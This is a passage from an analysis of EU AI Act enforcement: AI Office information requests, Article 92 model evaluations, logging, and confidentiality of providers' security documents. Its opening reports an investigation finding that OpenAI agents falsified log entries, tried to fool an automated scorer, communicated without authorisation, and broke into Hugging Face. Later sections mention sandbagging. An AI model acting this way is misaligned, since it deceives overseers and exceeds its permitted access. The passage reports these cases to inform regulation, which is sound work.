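OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' conduct. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's premises, took no payment, and published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the work in enough detail for a regulator to judge how far to rely on it.

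OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between 7 and 13 July. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, it did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators also left aside the agents' unauthorised communication during training since May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. They therefore examined almost nothing that would help an official decide whether OpenAI protects its weights adequately.

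Within that scope, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, and let them question staff. They also had a copy of the message board on which roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators found no sign that it had. To check for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 would almost certainly have exposed a gap of 5 per cent, though it could not reveal messages already deleted from the board. The investigators thought large-scale deletion unlikely but could not rule it out.

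The investigators' most useful finding for a regulator is that agents had deliberately falsified log entries in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, so that the log showed one command while the agent ran another. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, because the recorded command did not match its result. An official reading only a written summary of the logs would not have seen the mismatch, and even a summary OpenAI supplied in good faith would have been wrong wherever the agents had altered the record.

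From the raw reasoning, the investigators also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the hacking test. The difference matters when a regulator assesses repairs, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

If all three investigators worked eight hours on each of the six days, they had under seven minutes per transcript, and some agents had run for days. They therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. The AI Office would face the same problem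 with logs this large, and it would at least need to read them with a model that was not under investigation.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a high-level account of its scope and terms. In return, the investigators negotiated wording to mark the gaps and a statement at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. One marked gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research prototype. Security reviewers could use the same arrangement to tell readers whether hidden material would change the conclusion without revealing it. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

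According to The Decoder, METR has since called for outside investigations that also cover root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would work. METR concedes that such investigations could take weeks or months. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and help identify improvements. If CrowdStrike wrote a report, it would be closer to a security audit than the METR and Redwood work was, and the AI Office could ask for it.

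### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the week of Monday 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to that Monday. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on the Wednesday, from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that the Commission had used its new powers that week. A law firm's account on Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, which is too late. That weekend Virkkunen posted about the Commission's enforcement on LinkedIn, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* reported, and the wrong date probably comes from her post.

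Reports also differ on who got the security questions. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, in Italian, on requests to more than 30 companies "in two main areas". Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also drew on a spokesman, and her summary reads as though every company had to answer on everything. Virkkunen was more precise, telling Euractiv that the security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, while the Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Mätzler likewise reports that only providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. Only this reading fits the law, because Article 55 does not bind other providers. The Commission has not published how many companies got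 the security questions.

Even some of those providers received no security request. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them in recent months. The Commission describes such technical compliance dialogues as its first tool of choice. A conversation leaves fewer documents to steal than a written reply. But fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests, so a provider that gives a misleading answer in a meeting runs less risk, and the AI Office has no signed text to hold it to later.

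### Article 91 and the simple request

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation the provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any further information necessary to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

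The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it answers falsely. If the Commission demands the information by formal decision, the company must answer and can also be fined for an incomplete answer. Mondaq describes the same two steps for AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. On that wording, a provider that ignored even a "simple" request would risk a fine. Euractiv describes a gentler procedure, in which the company risks a fine only after the Commission has repeated an unanswered request.

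The difference would matter to a provider that considers a question too dangerous to answer in writing. If the provider may lawfully decline a simple request, it can offer an alternative, such as letting officials read the material at its offices. If not answering is already an offence, its lawyers will probably advise it to write something, and it will likely send a reply too vague to endanger itself or inform the AI Office.

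Under Article 101, the fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the ceiling is EUR 600 million. The same ceiling applies to breaking Article 55 itself, so hiding bad security carries no higher maximum fine.

This affects whether a badly defended provider has reason to tell the truth. Suppose an honest admission would cost it a fine A, and being caught lying by the AI Office would cost it A plus a second fine L. Lying then costs less on average whenever the chance of being caught is below A/(A + L). If the two fines are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and officials reading documents in Brussels would struggle to catch that many lies. If the Commission treats admissions leniently and A is only a tenth of L, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. This calculation leaves out reputation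 and the conscience of the staff who would have to write the lie, but it suggests that lenient treatment of frank answers would do more for honesty than a higher ceiling on fines. The Commission's promise of patience with signatories that fall short in good faith should therefore encourage honest answers.

### What the AI Office asked about security

Virkkunen described the questions to Euractiv in general terms. They covered:

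- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, and in particular how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The question about theft is the most dangerous to answer fully and among the hardest to check. A signatory's Model Report should already describe its defences, so the AI Office learns something new from a reply only if it includes further details, such as test results or the number of people with access. The AI Office cannot confirm such details remotely.

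Answers about outside evaluators are easier to verify, since the AI Office can ask the evaluators whether they had the access the provider claims. The evaluators' names are the sensitive part, because a thief could target a small research group with privileged access to a model instead of the company itself. The provider could reduce this risk by giving the number of evaluators and the kind of access they had, but naming them only in a meeting.

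The question about outside recommendations may produce the best evidence for the least risk. A company that has received 40 recommendations can report how many it accepted, how many it has carried out and how long the oldest has been waiting. Those figures show whether the company acts on criticism but don't describe any flaws. Other people wrote the underlying reports before the AI Office asked, so a false count could be contradicted.

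The fourth question would have missed the July incidents because it concerns monitoring after release, and the agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test. A provider could answer truthfully and completely by describing excellent monitoring of its customers, even if it left its own research systems largely unmonitored. A detailed answer could also reveal the provider's alarm thresholds.

### The replies and the November questions

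For weeks the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. By October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* had named both as companies Brussels wanted information from. Hardwareluxx, again relying on Euronews, reported that the Commission had found their voluntary accounts of the incidents insufficient. The Commission had not established any infringement at that point.

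Virkkunen gave an update in Lisbon on 9 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had replied to the August requests and the AI Office was analysing their answers. On Friday 6 November, the Office had sent further questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. She confirmed that both companies had reported incidents but complained that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

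That last remark shows the limit of written answers. If the AI Office had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its agents had broken into another company, OpenAI would have answered no in good faith. A fine for a misleading reply can punish lying and carelessness, but it cannot make a company disclose what it does not know. The AI Office can at least ask, for every incident, who noticed it first. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and outside researchers exposed the RubyGems case, whereas Anthropic found its three breaches by searching its own records. A provider that usually learns of its incidents from others has weak monitoring, even if its policies look good.

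Incident counts also allow a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody has reported, and a thief would learn almost nothing from them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a provider lists 12 incidents and outsiders independently know of 6, of which 3 are on the provider's list. The provider has listed half of the outsiders' incidents, so if it has also listed half of all incidents, the true total is about 24. The two sides must agree on what counts as an incident, and the estimate will be too low because large incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

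The method needs outside sources, and the AI Office has been building some. Mätzler's analysis of 2 December mentions a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on others' models, and a whistleblower tool, through which an employee could contradict an employer's reply. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was also setting up its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on providers' statements alone. Mätzler reads the requests as the end of a grace period. In Lisbon, Virkkunen had described information requests as the first step and formal investigations as a possible later one.

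## The Commission's power to examine a model itself

A written reply to the AI Office contains only what the provider knows and chooses to disclose. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. But this power covers access to the model, while the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 also covers the model's physical infrastructure. An evaluation can therefore settle some security questions but reveal little about others.

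### When an evaluation may begin

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's official online text, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. It may check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate risks at Union level from a systemic-risk model, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, according to the Commission's *Article 90*. Before either kind of evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

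The compliance ground fits security best, because Article 55 requires providers to protect the model. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's replies to the information requests of August and November leave the AI Office unable to judge their defences, the condition for an evaluation is met. The Act does not define "insufficient", so a provider that answers vaguely to protect its defences may give the Commission grounds to demand access to the model, and that access is more sensitive than a full answer would have been.

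Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. The provider cannot insist on this dialogue, but if it takes place, it is the provider's best chance to suggest a safer way to answer the AI Office's questions.

### What the Commission can demand

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the AI Office's enforcement powers began. The Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the means, components and conditions of access and sets a time limit. It may ask for:

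- an API, the interface through which software sends a model questions and receives answers;
- internal access, up to every level that the provider's employees have;
- the source code;
- the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model.

The list is open-ended. The Commission may also set a minimum connection speed, and the provider must remove any constraint that would materially impede the evaluation. A provider that supplied a working but very slow interface would therefore break the rules.

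The Commission had published a draft on 12 March 2026 and taken comments until 9 April. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that employee-level access would mean something different at each company. The association wanted the Commission to limit itself to access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The Commission kept the clause on employee-level access and added that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is a looser test.

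The employee clause is less of a security risk than it looks. If no single employee at a company can copy the weights, an evaluator with an employee's access rights can't copy them either. The risk is greatest at a company that gives too many employees too much access, and an evaluator given the same access will discover that weakness.

CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and internet companies, called the draft powers "unlimited" in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It wanted API access to come first, with deeper access only as a last resort. Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, argued the opposite. It cited METR's test of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its set-up could not rule out "sandbagging",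 where a model deliberately performs below its ability. It also asked for explicit access to versions of a model without its safeguards. The adopted text does not mention such versions, but the open list and the ban on material constraints probably cover them.

### What a test of the model shows about its protection

An evaluation can help the AI Office decide how much protection a model needs without examining its defences. METR's sample policy ties the required security level to a model's hacking ability. The AI Office could test a model on hacking challenges through an API and see whether the provider has assigned it the right level. A model that deliberately underperformed (sandbagging) would seem to need weaker defences than it does. The Code exempts models less capable than a freely downloadable one, and the AI Office could check a provider's claim to this exemption by giving both models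 the same tasks.

These tests add little security risk. A thief who stole the evaluator's API account could use the model much as a customer does, although an account for a version without safeguards would be far more valuable.

Access to the hosting infrastructure gives more direct evidence. Officials could check whether the provider encrypts the stored weights, which accounts can read them, and whether a chip's remote attestation matches the software the provider says it runs. Source code could show how an interface limits the data it sends out. A thief who stole an account with this access would get much of the information needed to plan an attack, and possibly a route to the weights.

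An official can learn almost nothing about how well a model's weights are protected by examining them, because the file looks the same whether the company guards it well or badly. Evaluators may need the weights to find hidden capabilities, but an official who only wants to know whether the weights are secure has no reason to take a copy.

If an evaluation showed that the weights were exposed, the Commission could order interim measures before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it needs an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement, meaning one that appears likely on first examination. CCIA Europe argued that the Act gives the Commission no such power over models, while Uuk supported the power and wanted it to cover models already on sale. The only measure the regulation names is keeping the model off the market, which would not prevent theft because the weights would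 still be on the provider's servers.

### Offices, staff and data centres

It is less clear whether the Commission can also inspect a provider's buildings and question its employees. The argument that it can is that evaluations exist to check compliance with the Act's obligations, which include protecting the model's physical infrastructure, and EU courts prefer readings that give a rule practical effect. The implementing regulation also mentions hosting infrastructure and employee-level access, which for some employees includes physical access to a data centre.

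The argument against a power to enter premises is stronger. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools", and entering premises is hard to describe as either. The implementing regulation can fill in the details of that power but cannot extend it. When EU lawmakers want officials to enter premises, they say so and add safeguards, as they did in competition law and in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

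| Rules | Whom they cover | Entry to premises | Questions to staff on site | Technical access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition law (Regulation 1/2003, Article 20) | Companies in general | Yes | Yes | Business records in any medium |
| Digital Services Act, Article 69 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Yes | Yes | IT systems and algorithms, with explanations |
| AI Act, Article 75a, added in July 2026 | AI systems under the AI Office's supervision | Yes, in the Union | Yes | Data and records in any medium; access to the AI system |
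| AI Act, Article 92 | General-purpose AI models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The model, its code, weights and hosting infrastructure |

On the better reading, the Commission can examine the servers that run a model but cannot demand to see the guards, visitor records, staff laptops or background check results. It would have to ask about these in writing, raise them in a dialogue or obtain the provider's consent to a visit. This is a serious limit, because several of the attack routes in RAND's list involve people and buildings.

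Some systems fall in between. A backup store holds the weights without running the model, so a provider could dispute whether the store "hosts" the model. The company's login system neither holds nor runs the model, yet an intruder would probably start there. The Commission could avoid some of these disputes by naming the systems in its decision and explaining why access to each is necessary.

### What the Omnibus changed

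The AI Omnibus, the amendments the EU passed in July 2026, introduced inspections, but for products. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the new Article 75a, AI Office officials may enter an operator's business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms for as long as necessary for the inspection. They must obtain court authorisation where national law requires it, and may call on the police if the company obstructs them. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, a report on the negotiations between member states, compared these powers to those in competition law.

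The powers cover only the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The amendments do not change Articles 88 to 94, which govern the supervision of model providers. Officials may therefore enter a developer's European office to investigate its chatbot, but they have no equivalent right to investigate how the developer protects the model behind it.

A product inspection could still turn up evidence about the model. The AI Office may use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, so a chance discovery could probably support a case under Article 55. But officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and a court would probably object if the product were a pretext for examining the model. The legitimate subject closest to model security is the cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI systems in Article 15, which will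 not apply before December 2027.

Extending Article 75a to models would have limited effect, because it covers only premises in the Union. Officials could visit Mistral AI's Paris headquarters, but not an American developer's training site in Texas. Under Article 92, a provider that sells its model in Europe must grant access wherever its servers are. For most frontier models, remote access is therefore the only power the Commission could use to examine the provider's main systems.

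### Choosing the experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can choose them through a call for expressions of interest, keep a standing list of candidates, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. The draft had made an "open and transparent" selection the standard route. The Commission kept direct appointments from the panel despite an objection from CCIA Europe that a panel that had raised the alarm about a model might then supply the experts who judged whether the alarm was justified.

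To judge an evaluator's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically excludes an evaluator. Uuk compared this with the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. He wanted the rules to cover research funding and free computing time as well, since an evaluator can depend on a developer without a contract. But he accepted that AI has few qualified evaluators, and proposed letting people move straight from developers into evaluation until August 2028.

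The adopted regulation requires each expert to declare their interests, which Uuk had found missing from the draft. It does not include his proposed 12-month ban on working for a provider after an appointment. For security, the lack of a ban may matter more than an expert's past employment, because an expert who has studied one company's defences could join a competitor a month later. The duty of secrecy would still apply, but the expert would take their knowledge of those defences to the new job.

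CCIA Europe also worried about one expert evaluating several competing providers. Like the AI Office's archive, such an expert would be a target because they would hold sensitive information from several providers. The Commission did not forbid these appointments, but it must take an expert's earlier appointments into account. With so few evaluators available, it will probably have to accept some overlap.

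Experts must protect what they learn and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must "take into account and assess" whether these protocols exist. The draft required it only to take them into account. CCIA Europe had wanted a strict, verified requirement and a duty to delete data. The adopted text applies Article 78(2) of the Act to experts, so they must have adequate cybersecurity and delete data they no longer need. It still sets no minimum standard, so an expert could have protocols that suit ordinary consultancy work but would not stop the attackers described in the provider's Security Goal.

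A provider may object to an expert if it gives reasons. CCIA Europe had noted that the draft lacked this right. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The regulation refers to experts already "appointed", so a provider may not learn an expert's name in time to object before the appointment. The dismissal clause also cites the wrong paragraph.

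### Switching off the logs

The sharpest dispute between industry and civil society concerned the provider's logs. The Commission may require a provider to stop logging the Commission's access to the model, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this because a provider that could watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe objected that logs are essential to security and that switching them off conflicts with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d). It suggested controlled evaluation environments and promises of confidentiality instead.

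Both are right about the danger they describe. An evaluator's account with no logging would be the most useful one for a thief to steal, because the provider could not see what the thief did with it. The draft would have let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" logging measures. The adopted text lets it order them only to "disable" the measures, so a provider can at least keep the software in place and switch it back on quickly.

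The Commission could keep its questions private while the provider could still detect a theft of the model's weights. The provider would stop recording what evaluators typed and what the model answered, but would still record which account connected, when, and how much data left the system. If evaluators collected 100,000 answers of 2,000 words each, at about six bytes a word, they would move 1.2 gigabytes. A model's weights might take up 1,000 gigabytes, so somebody copying them through an evaluator's account would move over 800 times as much data as the whole evaluation. Evaluators who study a model's internal calculations need to move far more data, so the provider would need to set a different limit on their transfers.

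The condition that logging stops only "to the extent necessary" supports this arrangement, which a provider should request in writing before the evaluation starts. Otherwise, if a theft occurred while the logs were off, the provider and the Commission would probably blame each other, and neither would have records showing what happened.

### How access adds risk

Every account that can reach the weights gives a thief another person to bribe or deceive. Suppose 200 employees have such accounts, and a thief has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of gaining control of each one. The chance of a thief gaining control of at least one is about 18 per cent. If ten experts also had accounts, the chance for each might be 1 per cent per year because they work from less secure networks. The total risk would rise to about 26 per cent if their accounts stayed open all year, but to about 19 per cent if the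 provider closed them after a month.

Uuk asked for longer evaluations because evaluators find more when they have more time, but the adopted regulation sets no minimum length. Longer evaluations conflict less with security if the Commission varies the depth of access over time. Evaluators could keep an API account for months and use accounts with access to the weights for only a few days, once they knew what they wanted to check.

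Where the evaluation takes place matters even more, because a copy of the model on the Commission's servers would need its own security measures. The provider would also have to enter that copy in the registry the Code requires, without being able to check how well the Commission protected it. The regulation mentions "access to model weights", not a transfer, so a provider can propose that experts work inside its own systems, under the same controls as its staff. The Commission decides how a provider must share live data, but may first invite the provider to propose another method. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft left out this invitation.

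A provider that considers the demands excessive has few other options. It can request more time before the deadline, giving reasons. It can argue that the access is not appropriate to the stated purpose, or challenge the decision before the EU courts, although a court case does not normally suspend the decision. It cannot refuse simply because access would be risky, and failing to provide access can lead to a fine under Article 101.

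### Who would do the work

The AI Office has few people for evaluations. If one evaluation occupied four people for three months, evaluating ten providers once a year would take 120 person-months, more than a quarter of what its 38 AI safety staff can supply. They must also read Model Reports and follow up on incidents. Outside experts would relieve the shortage, but each needs an account, and every extra account adds to the security risk.

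Skills may be scarcer than staff, because testing what a model can do and judging how a data centre protects its keys are different professions. The Commission's plan for the AI Office includes a lead scientific adviser to ensure the scientific quality of model evaluations. The adviser would help with questions about capability, but a security inspection also needs people who have defended or attacked large computer networks.

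In the Omnibus, the EU promised the AI Office "adequate resources", but without prejudice to the budget procedure, so the money still depends on annual negotiations. One of its recitals calls for enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise". Permanent staff would also be better for security, because officials who leave after a short contract take their knowledge of providers' defences with them.

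The Commission's own secure test environments could also add to the risk, depending on what they hold. An environment that only connects to providers' APIs would hold test questions and results, which are sensitive but would not let a thief run the model. One that held weights would be a target comparable to the providers. Hardware would not be an obstacle to holding them, since a single server with eight 141-gigabyte chips could just fit a 1,000-gigabyte model. If it held weights, the Commission would have to meet the standard of protection it is supposed to enforce, and no outside supervisor has the job of evaluating the AI Office under Article 92.

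## Confidentiality rules and the channels for security documents

The AI Office learns most of what it knows about a provider's defences from documents such as Model Reports, incident reports and replies to requests. Once a provider sends a document, whether the document stays secret depends on the platform that carried it, how the Commission stores it and who may lawfully read it.

### The sending platform

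Under the Code, the AI Office specifies the secure channel for Model Reports, and it chose EU SEND, a web platform where senders upload files and recipients log in to collect them. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires providers to use EU SEND for documents about their obligations. It lists Frameworks, Model Reports, serious-incident reports and the explanations that non-signatories must provide. It does not list replies to information requests, although the general rule seems to cover them.

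The Commission's competition department has used EU SEND for merger and cartel documents since November 2023. The department's page on the platform, *EU SEND*, lists message encryption, two-factor login, traceability and checksums, which show whether a file changed in transit. Each transmission can hold at most 4 gigabytes. If the AI Office applies the same limit, nobody could send it a large model by mistake, because a 1,000-gigabyte model would take 250 transmissions. For bigger submissions, the department suggests several transmissions or a physical carrier such as a USB stick. A stick is a poor choice for security documents, because anyone who finds a lost one can read it unless the provider encrypted it.

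If a platform encrypts a message only on its way to the server, the server holds a readable copy, and an intruder there can read every provider's files. With end-to-end encryption, the intruder would also need the recipient's key. EU SEND's predecessor, eTrustEx, supported end-to-end encryption, but the European Commission's *eTrustEx Web Component Offering Description* (2019) describes it as a setting that each project chose according to its needs. On its page for AI providers, the Commission promises confidentiality, integrity and authenticity but doesn't specify which setting the AI Office uses, so a provider should ask before it uploads its first Model Report.

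A provider should also ask who at the AI Office can open its messages. On eTrustEx, an organisation or a part of one formed a "party", and every user in the party could open the same messages. If EU SEND works the same way and the AI Office is a single party, most of its staff could in principle open every provider's report. Giving each provider's case team its own party would prevent this.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also uses EU Send. Its *Exchange of Information via EU Send* (2025) warns that administrators can sometimes see an encrypted message's subject, sender and recipient, though not its content, and advises users to keep sensitive information out of the subject line. A provider that titled a message "Unpatched flaw in key storage" could reveal a weakness to the administrators. The EDPS's set-up keeps messages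 for 12 weeks. The AI Office may have chosen another period, and deleting a message from the platform does not delete copies that officials have downloaded.

In evaluations and fine proceedings, providers must send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, the highest grade of signature in EU law, under the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755. The Commission accepts registered post or hand delivery only when digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult. It treats an unusable file as not received, so a provider that encrypted a reply and kept the key would probably miss its deadline.

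### Sensitive, but normally not classified

According to the EDPS, the Commission approved EU SEND for "sensitive, non-classified" data. This category covers information that the Commission must protect by law or because of its sensitivity, and a provider's security documents belong in it by default. Staff at the European Labour Authority may open such a document only if they need it for their work, and must keep it on secured office devices (ELA, 2024). These rules protect against gossip and lost laptops, but an intelligence service could get past them.

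EU classified information is subject to much stricter rules. It has four levels, from restricted to top secret, based on how badly disclosure could harm the interests of the Union or a member state. From the second level (confidential) upwards, readers need a security clearance. At every level, the information may be stored only on computer systems that the Commission has accredited for it. A precise account of how to steal a frontier model could plausibly meet the test for the second level, since a hostile state could use the model against a member state.

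A provider can't classify its own report, because only officials can apply an EU classification. Commission departments classify the information they create, and nobody may lower the level without the written consent of the department that set it. An AI Office assessment of a provider's weaknesses would fit these rules easily, but the provider's own Model Report fits badly because the company wrote it and still holds unclassified copies. The European Commission's *Recital 167* includes "the integrity of classified information" among the interests that authorities should protect, so lawmakers expected some of the material to be classified.

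Classifying everything would slow supervision. The Commission's approval of EU SEND does not extend to classified files, and officials and experts would have to wait for clearances. An American provider would need special arrangements to read the Commission's classified assessment of its own defences. The AI Office could instead classify only the documents in which it compares providers. A ranking of the weakest defences would help a thief more than any other document in the archive, and no provider needs to see it.

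### Article 78 and professional secrecy

Article 78 of the AI Act contains the main confidentiality duty, which applies to the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, source code, public security and the investigations themselves. The article therefore covers information that would help an intruder even if it is unlikely to be a trade secret, such as a rota of night guards.

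The authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and use their powers, which limits what the AI Office can ask for in an information request. A provider could object, for example, that officials don't need server names to judge whether a registry of weights works. But signatories to the Code send their Model Reports without waiting for a request, and are not allowed to redact them for security reasons. The test therefore does little to limit what goes into the Model Report, which normally contains the fullest description of a provider's defences.

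Article 78 also requires "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" for the information that authorities hold. The word "adequate" is as vague here as in Article 55, and the Commission is the first to judge whether its own measures comply.

Authorities must delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. But under Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can fine a provider up to five years after an infringement, or after the end of a continuing one. Each new investigative step, such as an information request, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. The AI Office can therefore argue that it needs to keep old reports as evidence for a long time.

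Suppose ten providers each send two reports a year. If the AI Office keeps them all, it will hold 100 reports after five years and 200 after ten. If it deletes each report when the provider's next one arrives, it will hold only ten. For each deleted report, it could store its own conclusions and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The provider would keep the report and produce it on demand. This would work only if losing a report carried a penalty, because otherwise a provider could hide an embarrassing one by claiming to have lost it.

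Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union adds a personal duty of professional secrecy. Officials may not disclose protected information, in particular about companies, even after they leave their posts. This should deter them from leaking it to journalists or competitors.

### Who else may read it

National authorities have no general right to the files on model providers. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended text of Article 88 still gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise these providers. A national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk product without information about the model inside it may ask the AI Office for the relevant information. How a provider guards its weights will rarely be relevant to whether, for example, a recruitment tool breaks the rules.

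Incident reports can circulate more widely, because Article 55 requires providers to send them to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. A report on stolen model weights could therefore end up in the archives of several countries, each with its own security and freedom-of-information law. Article 78 also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

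The scientific panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider on its behalf. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) makes this difficult by requiring at least a third of the panel's members to authorise the request, which means 20 people if the panel has its maximum of 60. The panel must show that it can't do its task without the information and that it is asking for no more detail than it needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

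Under Article 17 of that regulation, at most three people may read the reply: the rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors. They get temporary access through secure means that the AI Office provides. The rapporteur must first declare what the information is for and describe how the readers will keep it confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if it sees foreseeable risks to data security or confidentiality.

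This is a good way to limit access, but the AI Office bases its decision on the rapporteur's own description, and the regulation doesn't require it to inspect the rapporteur's office or laptop. The Commission also publishes the names and CVs of all members, which helps a thief identify whom to watch. The regulation gives less detail on what panel members may see when they advise the Commission after an alert. Their duty of secrecy still applies, but Article 17 covers only information that the panel requested.

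Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must also respect Article 339. Under Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission may end an expert's appointment for failing to protect confidential information, but the information may already have been disclosed by then.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be well placed to judge a provider's defences, but the Act gives it only a permanent seat on an advisory forum, with no right to see the provider's files. If the Commission asked ENISA for help with a case, Article 78's confidentiality rules would apply to the agency too.

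### Access to the file in a fine case

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send preliminary findings and let the company answer them. The company may then see the evidence, under detailed rules in the Commission's Regulation 2026/1755. The file may contain documents from others as well as the company's own. If the Commission brought a case against OpenAI over the July break-in, the file might include unpublished logs from Hugging Face. In a case about inadequate security, officials might also cite a competitor's defences to show what was achievable.

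The accused company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the whole unredacted file. The company must give the Commission their names in advance, and they may not pass on the contents, even to their client. The regulation does not forbid them from taking a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it, but they must report the move and give an assurance that they no longer have access to the file.

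It also sets no minimum security standard for the law firms involved. The Commission can make up for this because it chooses the technical means of disclosure and may require the lawyers to read some or all documents at its premises. A company whose security documents are in someone else's case should ask the Commission to require this. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold a document even from the outside lawyers if the harm to the company that submitted it outweighs its importance for the defence. This test does not consider harm to the public, who would bear much of the damage if a model were stolen.

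The Commission may set a deadline for companies to justify each confidentiality claim, supply a redacted version and describe what they removed. If they miss it, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A company that supplies documents voluntarily is treated as agreeing that the accused company may access them under these rules. A competitor that wants to help the Commission therefore has reason to wait for a formal request, or to leave out anything it would not want the accused company's lawyers to read.

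### Requests from the public

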